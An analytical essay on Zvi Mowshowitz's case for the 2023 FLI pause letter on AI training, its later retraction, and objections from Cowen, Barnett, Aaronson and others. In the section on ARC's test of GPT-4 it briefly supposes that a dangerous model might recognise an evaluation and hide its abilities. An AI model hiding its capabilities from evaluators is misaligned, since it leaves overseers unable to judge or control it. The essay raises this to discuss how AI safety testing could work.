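# Zvi Mowshowitz's case that the 2023 AI pause letter was net positive, and his later retraction

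## What the pause letter asked for and how it was received

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the "pause letter", an open letter asking AI labs to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Within days Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed it in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* (2023). He found serious flaws in the letter but was still glad it existed. He withdrew that verdict in October 2025, writing in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025) that he had been wrong.

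Mowshowitz writes a newsletter that collects what other people have said about a subject and responds with his own arguments, usually at length. When the pause letter came out, he had been writing about AI for less than two months. He was still thinking the matter through when he published his review, because he preferred to publish something good immediately rather than something better a week later.

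### The setting

OpenAI released GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, in mid-March 2023. On 23 March, the company introduced plug-ins, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI debuts new plugin feature for ChatGPT* (2023) reported. A language model alone can only produce text, and its information is limited to its training data. Plug-ins let the model read web pages, run computer code or act for a user through outside services such as Expedia and Instacart, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins*. OpenAI's testers had found that plug-ins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails and bypass safety restrictions, which was partly why the company started with a small group of users.

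A month before the pause letter, OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a statement on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI systems generally smarter than humans. OpenAI wrote that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the leading developers to agree to limit the growth of the computing power they use. FLI quoted this sentence in the pause letter and replied that the point had come.

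The two organisations disagreed about more than timing. In the same statement, OpenAI argued that releasing a series of gradually stronger systems was the careful approach, because people and institutions could adjust along the way. A halt in training would interrupt that series. OpenAI accepted that developers would probably need to coordinate on slowing down at critical moments, so it had not ruled out a pause in principle.

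### The demands

FLI said the labs were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control. It concluded that developers should build powerful AI systems only once there is good reason to be confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, with more confidence required for systems with greater potential effects. This rule would place a burden of proof on developers before they could build or release a system. Mowshowitz's biggest worry about the pause letter was that this burden came close to a ban.

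In the pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), FLI called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. On the day the letter launched, Jeremy Kahn pointed out in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (2023) that FLI had not explained how to verify a pause or measure a model's power.

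FLI called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not quickly arrange a pause. This request takes up one sentence of the letter, but much of the later dispute was about whether FLI was asking for a voluntary agreement or a law.

During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write and adopt shared safety protocols, with outside experts auditing and overseeing them. Any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", the high standard that criminal courts require for a conviction. In a footnote, FLI claims ample legal precedent for the phrase, but the example it gives is weaker. The AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, require that systems function appropriately and pose no unreasonable safety risk.

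Readers on LessWrong, a forum where many people concerned with AI risk write, noticed the difficulty at once. In the thread *FLI open letter*, one commenter doubted that any audit or protocol could establish safety to that standard, and worried that signing would imply a belief that someone could find one in six months. Another replied that the wording was "at least" six months, so a signatory who thought no such protocol existed could read it as support for an indefinite pause. Both readings are fair, because FLI stated no condition for ending the pause.

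Alongside the protocols FLI wanted developers to work with policymakers on a longer programme:

- new regulatory authorities dedicated to AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarking and similar methods for telling real material from synthetic and for tracing leaked models
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public funding for technical safety research
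- institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption

Tracking computing power is the item most closely related to the pause itself. Training a model at the scale of GPT-4 takes many specialised chips, and a regulator who does not know where those chips are cannot tell whether anyone is breaking the agreement.

### What the pause did not cover

FLI narrowed its request on 31 March in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The pause would apply only to the very small number of organisations able to train a system beyond GPT-4. Mowshowitz estimated that there would be at most four of these over the following six months. The pause would not stop AI research and development in general or affect systems already on the market. OpenAI could have kept selling and refining GPT-4, collecting data from its users and going ahead with the plug-ins.

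FLI suggested measuring "more powerful" by the total computation used to train a model, with the pause applying above some threshold. This is workable in principle, but in March 2023 outsiders could not say where GPT-4 itself lay on that scale, because OpenAI had not disclosed how it built the model. Akhil (2023) remarked on the omission that same week in the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*.

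FLI conceded that the full set of measures would take longer than six months. It mainly hoped that the companies then racing each other would use the time to agree on how to proceed more safely. Its FAQ dropped the words "at least" and described the pause as lasting "for 6 months". As a precedent, FLI cited the 1975 Asilomar conference. Biologists had halted experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different sources) because of possible hazards. The conference prohibited some experiments and set rules for others, and the research then resumed.

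The FAQ includes a guess that the labs would themselves like a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue. Even if that was right, it would change nothing while each lab kept the wish to itself, because a lab that stops alone falls behind. Each lab would have to know that the others were willing, and that the others knew it was willing too. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that the others know it. Competitors often lack common knowledge when they fail to agree to a restraint that none of them would adopt alone. A public statement with many signatures is one way to create it.

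Such a statement can also move the Overton window, the range of positions people can voice in public without being dismissed as extreme. One LessWrong commenter defended the pause letter on roughly this ground, arguing that even if no lab complied, scientists, politicians and journalists who wanted to raise the dangers of AI could now cite it.

A pause could itself create a problem known as hardware overhang. Chip factories keep running while training is stopped, so if a pause goes on long enough, labs end it with far more computing power than they had at the start. The first model they then train may be much more capable than the last one, without the intermediate steps that people might have learned from. The severity of the problem depends mostly on the length of the pause, and Mowshowitz thought six months was too short for it to matter much.

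### Two kinds of danger

FLI argued for the pause largely through four questions. It asked whether people should let machines fill the news and the internet with propaganda and falsehood, and whether they should automate every job. It also asked whether they should create nonhuman minds that could one day outnumber and replace humans, and whether they should risk losing control of civilisation.

The questions about propaganda and jobs concern near-term harms, which AI can do while people remain in full control of it. Some of these harms had already begun in 2023. The questions about replacement and loss of control concern existential risk, the possibility that AI kills everyone or permanently takes control of the future from humanity. Someone can worry a lot about one and very little about the other, and the remedies differ. A rule on labelling synthetic images would not help with a system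 that its makers cannot control, and existing models could still write propaganda if future training runs were limited.

FLI's letter mixed existential risk with other harms from AI throughout. The references for its opening sentence list Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about existential risk, directly below a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues on the social and environmental costs of large language models. Bender objected publicly to this use of the paper. Mowshowitz also objected to the mixture, but from the opposite side, because his concern was existential risk.

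### Signatures, real and false

FLI's staff wrote the text and consulted experts including the deep learning pioneer and Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and the leading computer scientist Stuart Russell, as well as the heads of several nonprofits. Bengio and Russell both signed, as did Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the politician Andrew Yang and Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI. Some employees of Google DeepMind and Microsoft signed too, but nobody from OpenAI did, according to VICE's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess*.

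Signature counts from the first week vary widely. Kahn counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March. Two days later, Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* gave more than 1,800, while FLI claimed over 30,000 in its newsletter. The gap is probably because FLI kept collecting signatures but stopped adding them to the public list so that checking could catch up. FLI's page for the letter now shows 31,810, so the total has hardly moved since that first week.

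The checking was necessary because people had signed the letter with names that were not their own. The letter is dated 22 March, and FLI had sent it to journalists under embargo, but someone shared it on social media early and the false signatures began. The names of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Bill Gates appeared near the top. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's vice-president, told Brandon Gorrell, in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, that both signatures were fake and that FLI had removed them and tightened its vetting. Altman's name then reappeared, along with that of the rapper Ja Rule. Other false signatures included those of Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist at Meta, and Xi Jinping.

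Commenters on LessWrong were exasperated by how FLI handled the signatures. Two of them had once run a petition and had read every name before posting it, which caused a delay of a few hours. FLI let names appear first and deleted the false ones as it noticed them. By the time it removed LeCun's name, he had already heard that he was on the list. Several people working in AI told Gorrell that they did not trust any of it. The unreliable list was a real failure if the purpose was to show publicly who supported a pause, though it has no bearing on whether a pause was a good idea.

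Many of the genuine signatories seem to have signed more out of concern about the direction of AI than out of support for the particular measure. Mostaque wrote that he did not think a six-month pause was the best idea. The psychologist Gary Marcus called the text imperfect but right in spirit, and Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, signed without agreeing with all of it. According to *Fortune* (2023), Musk, by far the best-known signatory, told a conference in June that he had never thought anyone would agree to the pause and had wanted to put his view on record.

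The letter was under two pages long but received enormous publicity. It led the six o'clock news on BBC Radio 4, and most large American newspapers and broadcasters covered it. The labs were less enthusiastic. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had no comment on the first day, and a spokesperson for Anthropic, a lab founded by former OpenAI researchers, welcomed the debate without endorsing a pause. Altman later complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to *Fortune*'s *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023), an article about the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that he did sign that May.

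### Yudkowsky's refusal to sign

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent some twenty years trying to get the AI industry to take the danger of superhuman AI seriously, did not sign because he thought FLI understated the danger and asked for too little. In an article in *Time* published on 29 March 2023, he wrote that a six-month moratorium would be better than none and that he respected those who had signed.

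FLI wrote about AI becoming competitive with humans, whereas Yudkowsky was concerned with what happens once AI is smarter than humans, a threshold he thought a lab might cross without noticing. He expected that building such a system under present conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. Researchers would not have the usual chance to learn from failure, he argued, because a failure on the first critical attempt would leave nobody to try again. He also argued that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take thirty years or more, in which case a six-month pause would be of little use.

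He asked instead for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large clusters of computer chips, track every such chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model. The cap would have to fall over time, since better algorithms get more capability out of the same hardware. States would have to be willing to enforce all this, if necessary by destroying a rogue data centre in an airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

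This last passage drew most of the attention, and many people took it as a call for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky replied in an addendum two days later that he had not called for them. He meant that the states in the agreement should be prepared to bomb a data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation.

FLI hoped that a handful of companies would agree to wait, and that governments would step in if they didn't, while Yudkowsky wanted an international regime backed by armed force. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with existential risk from AI, agreed more with Yudkowsky's article in *Time* but still signed the pause letter as a step in the right direction.

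## How the argument for the letter works

Mowshowitz went through the pause letter topic by topic and gave his verdict near the end of his review. He never set out the reasoning as a single argument, but it comes down to four premises:

1. A six-month pause would change little directly. It would cost the labs little, and it would also do little to reduce the danger.
2. The pause would still be worth having, because it would show that competing labs can coordinate, and they need to start before the danger is obvious.
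3. The training of large models is the most workable point at which to limit AI.
4. People who want AI development to slow down should say so openly.

### Little cost and little benefit

Mowshowitz reasoned that under the pause OpenAI would have to stop training GPT-5 for six months, if it was training it at all, and that Google and Anthropic might have to interrupt similar projects. The labs could continue their other work, including fine-tuning (training an existing model further to adjust its behaviour). OpenAI would presumably use the idle chips to work on GPT-4. When it trained GPT-5, it could apply almost six months of extra progress, so the delay would also make the model stronger. He was not sure that waiting would be a mistake even for a lab that cared only about its own position.

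He discussed the pause again in April 2023 on the Futurati Podcast. According to the host's notes on the episode, *Should we halt progress in AI?*, he predicted that a moratorium would delay GPT-5's release by less than six months. Much of the easy progress in the meantime would come from learning what GPT-4 could do and building better tools for it. OpenAI was also struggling to meet demand for GPT-4, so it might not have been able to offer GPT-5 to the public immediately even if the model existed. Nobody can check the forecast because the labs did not pause, but it is plausible, since a release date depends on much more than when the training run starts.

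This premise is awkward for both sides. Anyone who thought the pause would badly damage progress had to explain how, given everything the labs could still do. Supporters could not claim that six months would make anyone much safer, and Mowshowitz accepted that. He saw little chance that GPT-5 would be an existential threat, though he did not put the risk at zero. He worried more about the plug-ins and other software that people would attach to such a model than about training it, and the pause would not have restricted any of that.

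### Coordination before anyone needs it

Mowshowitz therefore considered the pause important "almost entirely for its symbolic value" and for the groundwork it would lay and the precedents it would set. He wrote that the biggest barrier to coordination is often that nobody has faith in the others. A pause would give the labs some evidence of whether they could trust one another. He expected them to use the time to agree on at least some safety protocols, and he hoped the momentum would later lead to better regulation.

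Mowshowitz agreed with the physicist Jess Riedel that anyone who wants coordination later should start now, even if now is in some sense too early. "When it isn't too early, it is already too late," he wrote. He did not think people would know when they were one step away from a dangerous system, so they could not wait for that moment to begin negotiating.

Others have made the same argument since. *AI pause the case for ASAP* argues that doing something once makes it much easier to do again, and that nobody should attempt the most important action in the world for the first time when it matters. A commenter replied that it depends, citing the politics of pandemic measures. That is a fair worry. A country that has been through one lockdown has the procedures for another but may have lost the patience. Similarly, a pause that seemed to have prevented nothing could make the next one harder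 to get.

Riedel's precedent, like FLI's, was the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, and it fits quite well. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, that moratorium also began with an open letter. The biochemist Paul Berg, who had already put off some of his own experiments, met a group of colleagues in April 1974. In July they published a letter in *Science* asking researchers to stop until an international conference could assess the hazards. Many scientists protested, but all of them complied. After the conference, the US National Institutes of Health issued strict guidelines in 1976. Within a few years it was clear that the dangers were minimal, so the biologists had acted too early, in Riedel's sense, but their rules still worked.

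Berg and his colleagues also had several advantages that FLI lacked. They worked in the field they were asking to stop, whereas nobody from OpenAI signed the pause letter. Their moratorium had a natural end, the conference. The NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withhold support from anyone who ignored the guidelines, while nobody had similar power over the AI labs in 2023.

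Commercial interests were present in the 1970s too. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Stanford University filed a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, in the middle of the moratorium, and Genentech was founded in 1976. So scientists could stop certain experiments while their universities prepared to make money from the technology, much as Mowshowitz expected the AI labs to keep building products. But the AI labs were already competing for customers, which makes restraint harder.

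The claim that labs would give up little by pausing is in some tension with the claim that a pause would prove something. A lab that gives up almost nothing for six months has not shown that it would give up something valuable. Mowshowitz's best reply is probably that rivals will only make a first agreement if they give up little, and that it still gets them into the habit of talking. He made a similar point on the podcast, that even a process that achieved little this time would be practice for handling a real problem.

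### The test of GPT-4 as a rehearsal

Mowshowitz compared the pause to an earlier safety test. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, tested whether the model could pose an existential threat. He was glad that OpenAI had brought ARC in but thought the test had almost no chance of catching a dangerous model.

ARC had tested a substantially less capable version of GPT-4 than the one OpenAI released. ARC tried to get the model to act as an agent, pursuing a goal over many steps, but put in far less effort than Mowshowitz expected from the public within a week. The plug-ins came after the test, and he thought that if GPT-4 was dangerous at all, it would be in combination with them. The test also came too late for the worst case, because a model dangerous enough for ARC to catch would already have been unsafe to train. Such a model might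 also have recognised the test and hidden its abilities.

He still valued the test as practice. People had now run one and could work out what a serious one would require, and even a much better test would cost only a tiny fraction of the cost of training the model. He thought a pause would be useful in the same way, achieving little by itself but making a later, more serious effort easier.

The comparison is limited because ARC's test took place, so people could learn from its faults. They can learn very little about how to run a pause from one that no lab joins.

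The test and the pause could also work together. *Coordinated Pausing* notes that the existing calls for a moratorium were not tied to tests for dangerous capabilities, and considers how developers could coordinate to pause if one of them finds sufficiently dangerous capabilities in a model. A lab could agree to this without believing that today's models are dangerous. But the scheme would depend heavily on the quality of the test, and Mowshowitz's doubts about ARC's test would fully apply.

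### Why limit training

Mowshowitz favoured limits on training because he saw no other enforceable limit. Training a large model is slow and expensive, and requires specialised equipment, expertise and good data. Once the model exists, almost anyone can build on it. He saw little hope of controlling what people did with GPT-4, and almost none for Llama, a Meta language model that was already circulating outside the company's control. A ban on plug-ins would be hard to define, and programmers with access to the model could mostly get around it by writing short scripts.

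Mowshowitz thought the more immediate danger lay in what people would add to a model after training. He still wanted to restrict training because, if nobody can control those additions, the last chance to act is before the model exists.

Mowshowitz's premise that a limit on training is the easiest to enforce is convincing, but it doesn't show that such a limit would be enough. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a much stricter regime, points out that AI improves through both more computing power and better algorithms, so progress can continue through one if only the other is limited. AI that can automate much of AI research would make this worse, because it could find more efficient algorithms to make up for the missing hardware. Mowshowitz in effect conceded the point when he predicted that GPT-5 would come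 out of a pause stronger. A limit meant to last for years would have to cover research on algorithms as well, or become stricter over time.

### Saying it openly

Mowshowitz was happy that those in favour were "finally making the calls for such moves explicit". He thought many of them had held back until then because they worried about offending the wrong people or about the unilateralist's curse, in which many people could each take a risky step alone and the one who most overestimates its benefits is likely to take it. He agreed with Jim Babcock, a supporter of the letter, that people who wanted AI to slow down should have been louder about it sooner.

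If people state what they believe, others can argue with them, and Mowshowitz counted that as a gain in itself. This part of his case does not depend on any lab acting on the letter.

### The two flaws he conceded

Mowshowitz regretted that FLI had mixed near-term harms with existential risk, but he was very confident that it had done so on purpose, because a pause in training was the only readily available step that could prepare for both. The podcast notes describe the mixture as a strategic decision to get more people to sign. If that was the aim, he did not think it had worked well. He wrote that few people who care mainly about near-term harms would accept the "peace offering".

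The mixture also affected the burden of proof, for which he offered different wording:

| | FLI's pause letter | Mowshowitz's version |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone develops a powerful system | People are "confident that their effects will be positive and their risks will be manageable" | People are certain that it "can be contained and does not pose an existential risk to humanity" |
| Before anyone deploys it | No separate condition | "robust publicly available risk assessments" |

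Under FLI's wording, a developer would have to show that a system's effects were good overall, and lost jobs would presumably count against it. Mowshowitz compared this to how American regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration work, except that the burden on AI would be even heavier. He thought it came close to a ban that FLI had not admitted to. FLI's examples of technologies on which society has already "hit pause" give some support to this suspicion. They are human cloning, inheritable changes to human genes, eugenics and gain-of-function research, which can involve making viruses more dangerous, and most of these pauses were not limited to six months.

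Mowshowitz thought it was reasonable to want a full halt, if not now then fairly soon. But he argued that someone who wants one should simply write that powerful systems "should not be developed" instead of setting a standard that nobody can meet.

His version has a similar problem. It drops jobs and propaganda from the decision to develop a system, but it replaces "confident" with "certain", which is a higher standard. He estimated that the risk from GPT-5 was low but not zero, so a strict reader could use his sentence to forbid GPT-5 as well. He probably did not mean it so strictly, since he says in the same post that he would settle for an acceptably small risk and would not require mathematical proof. His wording is still better than the letter's because it makes clear which danger would justify stopping.

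### What the verdict rests on

Mowshowitz thought the letter's wording was seriously flawed, but he was glad the letter existed and would have been "thrilled" by an actual pause. In his 2025 retraction, he withdrew his approval of the letter's existence and recalled that he had declined to sign it.

The three do not have to agree. Someone can want a pause and still wish FLI had never published this particular request for one, or think a six-month pause pointless and still welcome the argument the letter started.

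Most of Mowshowitz's reasoning supports a pause, but he wrote in the review that he saw little chance of one. According to the podcast notes, he thought it unlikely that any company would give up its momentum, though he saw a few hopeful signs, such as OpenAI's decision to hold GPT-4 back for months before releasing it. Since the benefits of coordination depend mainly on labs actually coordinating, judging the letter means multiplying those benefits by the small probability that it would work, then adding its effects, good or bad, if the labs ignore it.

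Mowshowitz gave no number for that probability. If it was one in fifty, and an ignored letter does some harm on balance, the good from a pause would have to be 49 times that harm for the letter to break even. The letter might still be a good bet if a pause greatly improved the odds of avoiding extinction, but he had argued that the direct effect of a pause would be small.

If nobody pauses, as is likely, the verdict therefore depends mostly on the value of speaking openly. The flaws Mowshowitz conceded weaken his case more than he allowed, because they make the letter a poor example of people saying exactly what they think. FLI was open about wanting the labs to stop. By his account, it was much less open about why, since it put existential risk alongside jobs and propaganda, and about how long the pause should last, since its standard for resuming might never be met.

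Even without a pause, the letter could have helped coordination by creating common knowledge that many people were worried, including some inside the labs. But if every lab ignored a public request, each could also lose faith that the others would cooperate. If lack of faith is the main barrier to coordination, as Mowshowitz believed, a failed request could make coordination harder. He did not weigh that possibility in his overall verdict in 2023.

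By 2026, Mowshowitz was treating preparation and action as separate requests. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, he praised a statement by employees of AI companies for separating preparation for a future intervention from a call to intervene now. FLI had asked for both in the pause letter, so anyone who wanted to prepare for a pause but thought March 2023 was too soon for one could not sign in support of preparation alone.

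### Whether this is an argument about the Overton window

In his 2023 review of the letter, Mowshowitz wrote about groundwork, precedent and making the call explicit. He did not use the phrase "Overton window" there, but he did soon afterwards when discussing Yudkowsky's article in *Time*, in connection with getting real solutions into a future window.

A claim about the Overton window is a prediction about how other people will react, so it can be wrong. A badly worded letter can make the position less respectable. The argument for openness is partly about honesty, so it can hold even if nobody changes their mind. Mowshowitz seems to have meant mainly the argument for openness, although he clearly hoped that more people would speak up as a result.

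There is a little evidence that the window was moving at the time. One commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, the LessWrong copy of Yudkowsky's *Time* article, reported that what it seemed possible to talk about had changed significantly over the previous few weeks. Those weeks probably include the release of GPT-4 as well as the pause letter, so it is hard to say how much of the change FLI caused.

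## The objections and Mowshowitz's answers

Much of Mowshowitz's review is about the people who opposed the pause letter. He sorted their objections into reasonable ones and ones that were "not as good".

Mowshowitz listed seven reasonable objections. He conceded two of them himself, that the letter mixes different dangers and that it sets a burden of proof nobody could meet. Four others are that regulation tends to go wrong, that enforcing a pause by law would be oppressive, that a pause would build up a hardware overhang, and that OpenAI would lose its lead. The last is that AGI is far away or that language models do not lead to it. The economist Robin Hanson, who opposed the letter, saw little risk of AGI. Jessica Taylor refused to sign partly because she thought language models were a distraction that made AGI less likely. Mowshowitz agreed that anyone who believes this shouldn't support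 a pause.

The weak objections include complaints that FLI marketed the letter badly, attracted the wrong signatories, or left out details that could not have fit in a page and a half. Someone at a gathering also told Mowshowitz that companies cannot legally agree to a pause or put anything ahead of their core business. He called this false. He was probably right about the duty to shareholders. In the EA Forum's thread on the letter, one commenter thought it fairly clear that companies have no duty to maximise short-term profits, but added that shareholders would soon replace a board that gave up too much. Mowshowitz did not discuss agreements between competitors, which are a harder legal question because antitrust law restricts them.

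Mowshowitz's sorting of the objections works better for judging the pause than for judging the letter. Bad marketing is no reason to reject a pause, but he also asked whether it was good that the letter existed, and that depends a lot on how well FLI handled it. Some of the objections he called weak therefore bear directly on his own verdict.

### Government, and pauses that never end

Mowshowitz considered the economist Tyler Cowen the leader of the opposition. In *The permanent pause?* (2023), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, Cowen granted that few people oppose most of FLI's policy programme. But he asked whether regulation ever works that well, even in simpler fields, and how the signatories expected Congress to handle the next debt ceiling crisis. In the letter he saw no awareness of public choice, the branch of economics that studies how politicians and officials follow their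 own incentives. He also recalled a Washington saying that nothing is so permanent as the temporary.

Mowshowitz replied that Cowen was asking too much of a two-page letter, since people can call for a pause before agreeing on what should follow it. He added that if good regulation takes a long time, that is hardly a reason to start later. Both replies are fair. He also partly agreed with Cowen about regulation. He thought it usually stifles progress, but that this might be what people need in the case of AI, and he was sure that some regulator would step in anyway.

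His main answer was that FLI was asking at most four organisations to pause for six months, not proposing a government programme, so the objections based on the failings of Congress and the saying about temporary measures did not apply. He wrote, "No one is suggesting this first step would be enforced politically."

But FLI had suggested something close to that. In the letter, which Mowshowitz reprinted in full, FLI asks governments to impose a moratorium if the labs cannot quickly arrange a pause. His answer covers only a voluntary pause by the labs, which he thought unlikely. On his own forecast, FLI would most likely have to rely on the law, and he had accepted that enforcing such prohibitions over time would have serious downsides.

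A commenter in LessWrong's thread on the letter thought a six-month pause would be good but refused to sign, partly because of this clause. The commenter considered it an empty threat, since FLI could not make governments do anything, and expected that if it did work, the result would be closer to chaos than to sensible policy. The commenter cited Mowshowitz's own writing about Covid as evidence of how badly governments use vague powers.

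*Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (Meyer, 2023) reports a related objection from the computer scientist Andrew Ng. Ng called the moratorium a terrible idea because only governments could enforce it, and having them pause technologies they do not understand would set a bad precedent. Mowshowitz found it strange to reject a call for coordination on the principle that nobody ever coordinates. He accepted that a proposal with no chance of success is not worth the effort, but this concession is awkward for his case because he expected the proposal to fail.

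Cowen (2023) also doubted that a voluntary pause would stay voluntary. In *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves*, he argued that merely announcing one would attract regulators and Congress, and perhaps lead to investigations. Politicians could then polarise the issue and extend the delay indefinitely, especially as it was unclear what proof would allow the labs to resume. This objection is better than his first because it applies even if every lab joins freely. The recombinant DNA moratorium is some evidence against it, since the research resumed even after the government became involved. But unlike FLI's pause, that moratorium had a natural end.

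### China

Cowen also complained that FLI said nothing about America's responsibility to stay ahead of hostile powers. This was a common objection. Meyer quotes the technology investor Daniel Petre, who saw no way that the Chinese or the Russians would stop just because American companies did. A LessWrong commenter told Mowshowitz that he had completely ignored the risk of China or another rival gaining an insurmountable advantage.

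The commenter was nearly right, since Mowshowitz's review mentioned China only when he listed Cowen's complaints and, in passing, when he argued that China could more easily ignore a limit on anything other than training. He gave a fuller answer on the Futurati Podcast. According to the host's notes, he thought that export controls and the Communist Party's tight control had left China substantially behind. He thought only Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could do this kind of research, with Facebook perhaps joining them eventually, and that China would not catch up in six months. He also doubted that China wanted a race. In his view, it needed AI mainly because everyone else had it, so it would benefit if everyone stopped and might even support a moratorium.

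The point about six months is convincing, but it gets weaker each time someone extends the pause. Mowshowitz was guessing about China's interests, as were the people who assumed China would race. One commenter in the EA Forum thread compared those people's reasoning to the American case for building the atomic and hydrogen bombs, when the United States exaggerated how close its rivals were. Another thought that a misaligned AGI would ruin China's ambitions for the century, so arguments for caution should have some influence in Beijing too.

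A commenter in the LessWrong thread gave a better reason to act in 2023 than either side's theory of Chinese motives. The commenter agreed that a pause would be stupid if nobody enforced it against rivals, but thought enforcement was feasible because so few organisations could train a large language model, and was unsure whether that would still be true a year later.

### Hardware overhang and OpenAI's lead

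Matthew Barnett, who writes about the pace of AI progress, argued in detail that a pause could make AI more dangerous. Mowshowitz called his critique concrete and thoughtful. A reader collected Barnett's main points in a comment on the AI blog Planned Obsolescence, under its article about the letter.

Barnett's main argument was about hardware overhang, which he expected to be worse because algorithms would also keep improving during the pause. He thought gradual progress was safer because researchers can test their safety ideas on each slightly stronger system and do not need everything to work the first time. Normally no company can suddenly make its training runs a million times larger, but after a long ban, one might be able to.

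Mowshowitz accepted this for long pauses but denied that it mattered much for a six-month one. Barnett's own later figures support Mowshowitz. In September 2023 Barnett wrote that the price of computation has halved every two to three years, and he cited an estimate that the computation needed for a given result in computer vision halves about every nine months. At those rates, a lab with a constant budget would have about 1.15 times as much computation after six months, and better algorithms would make that computation about 1.6 times as effective, for a combined factor of about 1.8. After five years, the combined factor would be about 400.

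This estimate is crude, because budgets were growing and progress in computer vision may be a poor guide to language models. Still, a factor of two is not the sudden leap Barnett feared, and the labs would have made most of these gains during those six months anyway.

Barnett also worried about OpenAI's lead. He thought it safer for one developer to be clearly ahead than for several to be level, because a clear leader has room to slow down when it gets close to something dangerous. One commenter in the LessWrong thread also preferred OpenAI in front, since it at least acknowledged existential risk and had a safety plan, unlike Meta or Baidu as far as the commenter knew. Planned Obsolescence, which favored slowing AI development, also warned that OpenAI might be the only lab the pause affected. The others could use the time to train models the size of GPT-4, and OpenAI might then attempt an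 even larger run than it had planned to regain its lead.

Mowshowitz was not confident that OpenAI was ahead in the ways that would matter in the long run. He also thought that if a six-month pause could cut into its lead, the lead wasn't worth much. That second argument is too quick, because a lab that loses six months of an eight-month lead has much less time for safety work before a rival catches up. He was more persuasive when he pointed out that the lead only helps if the leader would give it up voluntarily, at the right time and reasonably often.

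Barnett and Mowshowitz also disagreed about whether people would recognise the right time to pause. Barnett expected it to be obvious when AI was becoming dangerous, so people could wait until then to delay it. Mowshowitz thought nobody would know when they were one step away. If Barnett was right, a pause in 2023 would mostly have wasted goodwill. But Barnett later accepted that delaying now might make it easier to delay again, which is close to Mowshowitz's argument about practice.

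Mowshowitz's answers on overhang and on OpenAI's lead both assume that the pause would end after six months. In September 2023, Barnett argued that it might not. He put the chance that society would use open-ended legal restrictions to hold back advanced AI for more than ten years at between 10% and 50%. His best example is Germany, which ordered a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and eventually phased out its nuclear plants. He thought an AI pause would tend to continue by default because nobody knew how to prove a system safe, and because the longer the pause lasted, the more people would fear the jump at the end of it.

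The recombinant DNA moratorium, one of Barnett's examples of a moratorium that ended soon, was voluntary, while Germany's came from its government. That fits Mowshowitz's view that a voluntary pause is different. But FLI asked for a pause of "at least" six months and for safety beyond a reasonable doubt, and Barnett thought that kind of standard would keep a pause going.

### Aaronson's four questions

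Scott Aaronson put four questions to the signatories in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*. Aaronson is a computer scientist who was spending the year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety, though he wrote only for himself. He did not find extreme caution about AI absurd, and said that one major human tragedy caused by a generative model might be enough for him to support a pause. But he did not understand what the signatories believed.

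He thought that Yudkowsky's followers, whose position he did not share, could answer all four questions consistently. Mowshowitz's answers are similar but milder:

| Aaronson's question | How Yudkowsky's followers could answer | Mowshowitz's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Would the same reasoning have applied to the printing press, radio or the internet? | No. AI could become to humans what humans are to orangutans. | A firm no for existential risk, but "kind of, yeah" for the other harms in the letter |
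| Why six months? | It is far too short but better than nothing. | Six weeks would achieve nothing, and nobody would agree to six years. |
| When would it be safe to resume? | When people can explain mathematically why an AI will do nothing bad | When robust checks show that the existential risk is acceptably small |
| How can GPT-4 be both stupid and dangerous? | It is extremely impressive, and therefore terrifying. | It is impressive, and the worry is about future models. |

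Aaronson didn't understand why the proposed pause was six months until a colleague who had signed the letter explained that OpenAI's releases kept making academic papers on AI safety obsolete. He concluded that six months was just long enough to get papers into conferences. Mowshowitz found this too cynical, even for him. His own answer concerns what the labs might accept. That is sensible, but it doesn't show that anyone could finish useful safety protocols in six months.

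The question about resuming is the hardest. Mowshowitz wanted checks that a new model was nowhere near a dangerous threshold, yet he had just argued that the best existing test, ARC's, had almost no chance of catching a dangerous model. A commenter in the LessWrong thread thought a capabilities test could establish that a model was safe, but that no test of alignment (whether a model has the aims its makers intended) could do so yet. A model too weak to do serious harm is safe whatever its aims are. Mowshowitz's rule would therefore probably have let the labs resume with GPT-5, but it includes no way to approve a model strong enough to be dangerous.

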